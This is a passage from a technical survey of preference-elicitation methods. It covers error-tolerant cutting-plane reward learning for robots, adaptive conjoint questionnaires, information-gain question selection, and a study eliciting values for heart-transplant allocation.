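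The limit m applies to every batch, so an average error rate of m/N isn't enough. With m = 2 and batches of ten, if each answer is independently false with probability 0.2, a batch contains more than two false answers 32% of the time. The chance that θ* has not been eliminated after a dozen batches is then about 1%.

Raising m to 6 would give θ* a 93% chance of surviving 80 batches. But a candidate that agrees with each answer only by chance would survive a batch 83% of the time, so the agent would learn very slowly. Larger batches work much better because the share of false answers varies less. With 100 answers per batch and m = 30, θ* has a 95% chance of surviving eight batches, while a candidate that agrees by chance has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of surviving one.

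Xie and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of questions, but only for a person who never answers wrongly. The aim is a reward that predicts the person's answers to random comparisons with an error rate of at most e. With probability at least 1 − p, the number of questions needed is on the order of

ζ·(D·log ζ + log(log(1/e)/p))·log(1/e).

D is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of pairs for which each possible combination of answers matches some reward in the model. For a linear reward, it is the number of features. The disagreement coefficient ζ measures how many pairs there are on which nearly correct rewards still disagree. In the proof, each batch is large enough to halve the share of pairs on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree, so the number of batches grows with log(1/e).

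There is no such bound for conservative cuts. The guarantee is only that θ* remains in the set, which may stay large. Xie and colleagues expect a higher m to require more questions but don't calculate how many.

### When the reward is a neural network

Voting works for any reward that can score a motion. Xie and colleagues use a neural network with three hidden layers of 256 units, so θ contains more than 130,000 weights. The surface f_j(θ) = 0 is then curved, and storing the knowledge set or computing its volume is impractical. Instead, the agent keeps 16 sample networks and updates them in four steps after each batch.

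1. It replaces the step function H, and the threshold on the number of votes, with smooth curves, so that a small change in the weights changes the result a little.
2. Starting from the previous samples, it adjusts the weights of each network by gradient ascent to satisfy the vote thresholds of all batches so far.
3. It checks the results against the exact thresholds and discards the networks that fail.
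4. It makes up the number by copying some of the remaining networks and adding a little noise.

The robot plans its motions using the average reward of the 16 networks. It asks about a pair only if at least five networks disagree with the rest.

Sixteen samples can easily miss parts of the knowledge set, so θ* can be in the set without any of the networks being close to it. The simulated person's reward is also a handwritten formula that the network can only approximate, so there may be no exact θ* to preserve. This probably matters little in practice, because many different networks produce the same behaviour.

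The bound on the number of questions isn't useful for networks of this size. D is probably at least in the hundreds of thousands, and the proof requires batches larger than D, whereas the experiments used batches of ten.

### Tests with up to 30% false answers

Xie and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. Three were standard control problems: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged walker walk, and getting a humanoid to stand up. In two others, a robot hand had to turn a cube or a toy bunny to a given orientation, and in the last, a four-legged robot had to stand on its hind legs. A program with access to the true reward answered the questions, and the researchers flipped some of its answers at random in each batch.

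The baseline uses the reward learning from PEBBLE, an existing method. It fits three networks to all the answers with the Bradley-Terry model and uses the same planner. The table gives the average score under the true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The second column shows the score of a robot that plans with the true reward.

| Task | True reward | Baseline, no errors | Batch cutting, no errors | Baseline, 20% false | Batch cutting, 20% false | Baseline, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
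|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 52.3 | 130.7 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walker | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 401.8 | 447.1 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 84.2 | 117.9 | 69.3 | 106.5 |
| Hand with cube | −0.14 | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.24 | – | – |
| Hand with bunny | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.40 | −0.24 | – | – |
| Four-legged robot | −31 | −62 | −44 | −101 | −76 | – | – |

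With 30% false answers, batch cutting kept between 79% and 91% of its error-free score on the three control problems, and the baseline kept between 30% and 65%. The difference is clearest for the pole on a cart, where the baseline had already dropped to 101.4 with 10% false answers, while batch cutting scored 137.0.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the conservative cut. The baseline had three networks, compared with 16, and its choice model, unlike the one Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, made no separate allowance for random errors. Xie and colleagues describe several methods designed to handle false answers, such as training a second model to filter them out, but didn't compare their own method with any of them.

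They tested their own method on the walker with different values of m and 20% false answers. With m = 0, the score dropped considerably. Setting m for 30% false answers made little difference, which suggests that setting m too high is safer than setting it too low. Batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20 answers gave similar results.

In the main experiments, m matched the true error rate, and apparently no batch contained more than m false answers. Real people don't spread their errors so evenly, and they are more likely to be wrong about pairs close in value.

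### What each remedy must know, and what it pays

RAES requires a limit on the size of each error. The designer has to supply upper limits for A and γ, a lower limit on the user's initial experience, and the number of rounds. If these limits are too optimistic, or the user clicks the wrong item once, a cut can permanently remove θ*. Batch cutting allows errors of any size and requires the designer to supply only m, but one batch with too many false answers can also permanently remove θ*.

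The two methods also use their extra questions differently. RAES ignores the user's answers in most of its extra rounds. These rounds are still of some use to a film service because the user watches a film each time, though it may not be very good. Batch cutting uses every answer but learns less from each. With 20% false answers, Xie and colleagues ran between a third and 60% more batches than without errors. They asked 400 questions instead of 300 for the robot hand, and 1,500 instead of 1,000 for the humanoid.

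Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a method that works without knowing C, the number of false answers. Their agent guesses the value of an item and learns only whether the guess is too high. They first assume a limit m on C and protect every parameter that contradicts at most m answers. The protected set can have gaps, as in the route example, so they look for a plane with the whole set on one side. It may be that no individual answer gives such a plane, but they prove that one exists after on the order of d²·m answers. With d = 10 features and m = 1, that could be about 100 answers for a single cut.

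Several versions of the algorithm run in parallel, so there is no need to choose m. The regret is on the order of C·d³ times a power of log T. For corrections, Gupta and colleagues' algorithm has a much smaller upper bound on regret.

In principle, a few false answers need not add so many questions. In Ulam's game, a player has to find a number between 1 and n by asking whether it is above or below various values, and the other player may lie up to C times. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a result from 1980 that the best strategy takes on the order of log n + C·log log n + C·log C questions. For a number up to a million, 20 questions are enough without lies. If one lie is possible, the player could ask everything twice and settle any disagreement with a third question, which takes at most 41 questions in total. A counting argument shows that no strategy can guarantee success with fewer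 than 25, so it may be possible to do better than asking everything twice. But the optimal strategy keeps track of every possible pattern of lies, and the computation grows exponentially.

Asking more questions helps only if the errors are slips. A person who consistently overestimates how much they dislike turns will give the same wrong answer each time, so a vote will favour the wrong weights. For such a person, RAES's approach is more promising, because a few drives along the route with more turns might change their mind.

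## Choosing which pair of options to ask about

An agent that picks both options can decide where to cut the set of possible reward parameters. But each choice gives it only one comparison, while a demonstration in the environments that Amin and colleagues let the agent design gives more than one, so the agent has to choose each pair carefully.

### Cutting across the longest axis

Research on questionnaires has produced two geometric aims, which Sauré and Vielma (2019) call choice balance and post-choice symmetry in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*. For choice balance, the two options should be about equally good under the current estimate, so that the plane passes near the centre of the set. For post-choice symmetry, the plane should cut across the set's longest axis, which makes the remaining set rounder.

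Suppose a hotel website estimates that a guest would pay $60 per night for a balcony and $20 per night for breakfast. The knowledge set is an ellipse with half-axes of $30 for the balcony and $10 for breakfast. The price is a known reward, like the toll in the navigation example, so the website can move the plane by changing the price.

The website could offer two otherwise identical rooms, one with a balcony for $60 more. The plane then passes through the centre and cuts across the long axis. If the guest takes the balcony, the new MVEE is centred at $70 for the balcony, with half-axes of $20 and $11.50. The website could instead offer breakfast for $20 more, which cuts across the short axis and leaves half-axes of $34.60 and $6.70.

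Both new ellipses have 77% of the original area, as after any central cut in the plane, so the two questions are equally good judged by area alone. But after the question about the balcony, the estimate can be off by at most $20 in any direction, compared with $34.60 after the question about breakfast.

The price also matters. If the website offers the balcony at $75, a refusal leaves the centre of the ellipse inside the remaining region, half of the half-width from the cut, so the website has to skip the update. This happens 80% of the time if the true values are equally likely to be anywhere in the ellipse. An acceptance would shrink the ellipse to a third of its area, but on average 87% of the area remains, which is worse than the 77% that remains after a cut through the centre.

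Without a price, the plane would have to pass through the origin, and the two aims could conflict, as they did for RAES.

### Questionnaires that adapt to each respondent

Conjoint analysis is a market research method for inferring how much consumers value each attribute of a product. In the choice-based version, respondents choose between hypothetical products. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2003) proposed choosing each question based on the respondent's earlier answers. Their method stores the exact knowledge set and repeats four steps.

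1. It finds the set's analytic centre c, the point that maximises the product of its distances to all the faces.
2. It fits an ellipsoid around c and follows the longest axis to the edge of the set in both directions. This gives two very different candidates, θ₁ and θ₂.
3. It draws a random limit M. Among the products with c·x ≤ M, it finds the best one under θ₁ and the best one under θ₂.
4. It asks the respondent to choose between these two products and makes the cut.

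The limit in step 3 keeps the products about equally valuable under the current estimate, while θ₁ and θ₂ tend to rank them in opposite orders. If both searches find the same product, the method draws another M.

The polyhedral method assumes error-free answers. A follow-up, *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2007), points out that this assumption lets response errors propagate. The follow-up instead gives every answer a fixed probability of being correct, but the number of regions to track then grows exponentially with the number of questions.

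Sauré and Vielma keep a single ellipsoid instead. They treat θ* as a draw from a normal distribution with mean c and covariance matrix P, and they assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Let δ be the chosen option's features minus the other's, m the expected difference in value between the two, and σ = √(δᵀPδ) the standard deviation of that difference. After each answer, the new mean and covariance are

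c' = c + E(Z) · Pδ/σ

P' = P − (1 − Var(Z)) · PδδᵀP/σ².

Z is how many standard deviations the true difference in value lies above m. Its density is the standard normal φ(z) before the answer and proportional to φ(z)/(1 + exp(−m − σz)) afterwards. The exact distribution of θ* is no longer normal after an answer, so the method replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. Computing these requires only one-dimensional integrals, regardless of the number of features.

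The update resembles a central cut without the factor d²/(d²−1), so the ellipsoid never widens in other directions. Sauré and Vielma also tried the MVEE in preliminary experiments. It improved on the polyhedral method, but its widening added uncertainty, and the normal approximation did better.

Suppose the half-axes in the hotel example are standard deviations, and a guest who values the balcony at $10 more than its price takes it 73% of the time. If the guest accepts the balcony at $60, the estimate of its value rises to $81 and the standard deviation falls from $30 to $22, while nothing changes for breakfast. If the guest instead accepts breakfast at $20, the estimate rises only to $24 and the standard deviation falls from $10 to $9.10. The area is now 72% of the original after the balcony question and 91% after the breakfast question, so the question across the long axis is better even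 when judged by area. This is because the guest's likely errors are small compared with the website's uncertainty about the balcony.

Sauré and Vielma report that for an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, cutting across the long axis leaves an area about 20% smaller than cutting across the short axis. Their update formula gives an area 32% smaller if the two options differ by one unit of a single feature.

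### Finding the next pair by optimisation

With 12 yes-or-no features there are 4,096 possible products and about 8.4 million pairs. Sauré and Vielma show that the expected volume after the next answer depends on the pair only through m and σ. The best question has m close to zero (choice balance) and a large σ (post-choice symmetry). If no pair has both, the formula for expected volume gives the exact trade-off between them.

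The method approximates the formula with flat pieces over an 8 × 8 grid, then uses mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for optimising over yes-or-no decisions, to find the best pair. This took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per question on a desktop computer from 2012. The method optimises only the next question, so it can miss a better sequence of questions.

They simulated four groups of 100 respondents. The groups differed in how accurately respondents chose and how varied their tastes were. Each respondent answered 16 questions. The table shows how often the resulting estimates predicted the preferred option in 100 further questions. The last column uses the polyhedral method's questions but replaces its estimate with a full Bayesian one.

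| Simulated respondents | Ellipsoidal | Polyhedral | Polyhedral questions, Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy, similar tastes | 83% | 73% | 78% |
| Low accuracy, varied tastes | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| High accuracy, similar tastes | 89% | 83% | 86% |
| High accuracy, varied tastes | 87% | 84% | 84% |

The Bayesian estimate was as accurate as the ellipsoidal method's approximate estimate when both used the questions that method chose. The difference of three to six percentage points between the first and last columns therefore comes from the choice of questions. The rest of the advantage comes from handling errors better.

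The ellipsoidal method was worse at predicting market shares until the researchers recalculated every method's estimates using Bayesian inference. The method also had an advantage in the simulation, because the respondents followed the choice model it assumes and their weights came from the distribution it started with. When the researchers moved the true average away from the assumed one in one group, the ellipsoidal method still predicted 86% of choices, compared with 80% for the polyhedral method.

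### Questions that are too close to answer

Choice balance can produce questions that people can't answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes a robot trying to learn how fast it should reach for a plate. Every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better divides the range in half, but nobody can see the difference.

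Bıyık and colleagues object to volume removal, a popular way of choosing questions under a probabilistic choice model. Each answer multiplies a candidate's weight by the probability that a person with those parameters would give that answer, and the method picks the question expected to remove the most total weight. If the two options are identical, either answer has a probability of one half under every candidate. The answer then halves all the weights, and no question about two options can remove more on average. A question about identical options is therefore optimal by this standard, even though the answer teaches the robot nothing. They conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the optimisation usually stops at some other question.

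The objection doesn't apply in the same way to Sauré and Vielma's criterion, because their ellipsoid stays the same size when the two options are identical (σ = 0). The criterion therefore gives no reason to ask about such a pair.

Bıyık and colleagues recommend maximising information gain, which is

H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high if the robot can't predict the answer, and the second is low if a person with any given θ could answer confidently. For identical options both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half the candidate values of θ make one answer almost certain and the other half make the opposite answer almost certain, the gain is close to 1 bit. In the hotel example with noisy answers, the gain is about 0.48 bits for the balcony question and 0.14 for the breakfast question.

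Information gain also provides a stopping rule. The designer sets a minimum gain for each question, and the robot stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its minimum. With a minimum of 0.2 bits, the website would ask about the balcony but not about breakfast.

The researchers compared the two criteria with 15 people in simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people using a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was significant in the two simulations. At the end of each simulation, they saw one motion based on each learned reward and preferred the one based on the reward learned from information-gain questions. The real-robot study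 did not include this comparison.

The robot still relies on the choice model to estimate how easy a question is for a particular person. If the model overestimates how well people notice small differences, the robot will again ask about options that are too similar.

### Eliciting values for heart transplants

Donor hearts are scarce, so an allocation policy has to balance several aims. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the outcomes of whole allocation systems instead of choosing which patient should get a heart. They argue that questions about individual patients confuse what a policy should achieve with how it should achieve it.

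Each outcome has six features: the average life years gained per donor heart, one-year survival among waiting patients who receive no transplant, the share of patients transplanted within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups (patients from poor communities and patients who are biologically hard to match), and the average distance a heart travels. The researchers assume a linear utility with six non-negative weights.

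Their algorithm begins with up to 30 questions that cut the exact knowledge set. It uses the analytic centre as its estimate, as Toubia and colleagues do, and looks for the direction in which the set is longest around that point. It then takes a profile proportional to the centre and shifts it once in this direction and once in the opposite direction. The two profiles are equally good under the estimate, so the cutting plane passes through the centre. To keep the question answerable, the algorithm aims for a distance of 0.3 between profiles of length 1.

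People can also answer "too close to call". The algorithm then keeps only weights under which the two options differ in value by at most 0.01. This removes much more of the set than an ordinary answer does, but it also removes θ* if the person gives this answer when the options differ by 0.05 under θ*.

### Why the cuts need a second phase

If the remaining set is small enough after the first phase, every candidate in it is close to θ* and the algorithm can stop. This guarantees accuracy only after the questions have been asked. Nobody has proved a limit on how many questions this version of the cutting-plane method needs, and Zilberstein and colleagues report that it can fail to narrow the set further when they require high accuracy.

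RAES has a limit on the number of questions for a user who never makes mistakes, but that limit is 348 with six features and an accuracy of 0.05.

The second phase, iterative sieving, adapts an algorithm by Cohen-Addad and colleagues. Among profiles of length 1, the one a person likes best is proportional to the person's weights, so finding it also gives the direction of θ*.

1. The algorithm covers all non-negative profiles of length 1 with a fine grid. With six features and an accuracy of 0.05, the grid has millions of points.
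2. It removes every profile that can't beat the current best one under any weights that survived the first phase.
3. It draws a random sample from the remaining profiles and sorts it by asking the person to compare pairs.
4. It removes every profile that can't beat the best one in the sample, given the answers so far.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until few profiles are left, then asks the person to find the best of these.

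The ranking in step 3 rules out many profiles that the person never sees. For example, if the person prefers a to b and b to c, then any profile x for which a − x is a positive combination of a − b and b − c must be worse than a. On average, each round removes at least half of the remaining profiles.

With error-free answers, the final estimate is within ε of θ* when both have length 1. The expected number of questions is at most 30 plus something on the order of

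d²·log²(1/ε)·log(d·log(1/ε)).

For d = 6 and ε = 0.05, this expression is about 930 if all constants are 1, so the guarantee is much weaker than the performance in practice. Every method needs at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) questions in the worst case.

Wrong answers can add up in step 4, because the algorithm combines several comparisons to rule out one profile. The researchers therefore limit the total weight of the comparisons in each combination to 4. If each comparison is off by at most 0.01 in value, together they contribute at most 0.04 to the error. But with this limit, the bound on the number of questions no longer automatically applies.

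In simulations with six features and 20 random sets of weights, the combined algorithm needed fewer questions than either phase alone, and about as many as attribute-wise binary search, an earlier method with a nearly optimal guarantee. With noisy answers, the combined algorithm's error was 30% lower than that of attribute-wise binary search.

### What 26 people answered

The researchers shared the survey with members of academic communities, and 26 people completed it. Fourteen of them had doctorates, and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. The researchers excluded another 22 people who stopped early, after about eight questions on average.

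Participants answered an average of 39.8 questions from the algorithm, with a range from 17 to 74. Each participant then answered ten more, chosen at random, to test the learned weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% without the 12 that were "too close to call". The researchers also report 93.6% under a lenient standard that counts a wrong prediction as correct if the model favoured the rejected option by no more than 0.1.

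If a person's answers fitted the linear model perfectly, weights this accurate would rarely predict the wrong option. So most of the wrong predictions probably come from inconsistent answers or nonlinear preferences, and more questions of the same kind would not fix them.

To look for non-linear preferences, the researchers gave three language models the answers and explanations of the 13 participants who had explained at least one choice. The linear utility predicted 82.3% of these participants' test answers. The language models predicted between 64.6% and 73.1% on their own, and at most 79.2% when they also had the linear utility. The difference between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four of the 130 test answers. This suggests that the explanations added little, but it doesn't show that the participants' values are linear. Two of the three models, GPT-5.4 mini and a Mistral model with 7 billion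 parameters, were also small.

### From 26 sets of weights to a policy

The average weights were 0.37 for life years gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for transplants within a year, 0.10 and 0.09 for the two disadvantaged groups, and 0.04 for distance. Participants disagreed considerably, and for biologically disadvantaged patients the standard deviation of 0.16 was larger than the average weight.

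They then trained a neural network to allocate hearts according to these averages. The network learned from data for January to March 2019 by imitating an optimiser that was given in advance the donors and patients who would arrive. The researchers tested it in a simulation based on real records from April to December 2019.

| Policy | Life years gained per heart | Transplant rate, poor communities | Average miles | Utility | Share of the optimum |
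|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 4.53 | 58.8% | 610 | 0.308 | 66% |
| Most predicted life years first | 10.21 | 60.8% | 745 | 0.430 | 92% |
| Optimised for the average weights | 10.10 | 66.2% | 731 | 0.441 | 95% |
| Optimum with hindsight | 10.06 | 67.3% | 322 | 0.466 | 100% |

The optimum is the highest utility the optimiser found for the averaged weights when given all future arrivals. A share of 95% therefore means that lacking this information reduces the policy's utility only slightly. The share doesn't measure how well the policy matches what patients, doctors or the public want, because the weights come from 26 volunteers in academic communities.

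The percentages also depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding 0.1 to every policy's utility changes nobody's preferences, but it raises the current policy's share from 66% to 72%. Measuring how much of the gap between the current policy and the optimum a new policy closes avoids this problem. The optimised policy closes 84% of the gap, and the simple rule of maximising predicted life years closes 77%. That rule requires no questions about values, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the elicited weights. The weights matter more for fairness, since the optimised policy has higher transplant rates than the simple rule for both disadvantaged groups.

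Life years account for about nine-tenths of the optimised policy's gain over the current policy. The simulation has to estimate them with a statistical survival model, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived without the transplant. If the model is wrong, the gain could be much smaller.

### Pairs of chatbot answers

Simeone's master's thesis from Milan, *A Theory-Driven Approach to Large Language Models Alignment with Human Feedback* (2025), applies cutting planes to pairs of chatbot answers. Each answer has scores for properties such as length or style, and the algorithm predicts which answer a user prefers from the midpoint of the weights not yet ruled out. The pairs come from a fixed dataset, so the algorithm doesn't choose its questions. Simeone tested it with only two or three properties and generated the preferences from weights picked by hand. With two properties,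 it predicted every test preference correctly, even when its estimate was 0.38 away from the chosen weights. The preferences followed exactly the linear rule that the algorithm assumes, so this accuracy is unsurprising and gives little evidence of how well the method would work with real users.
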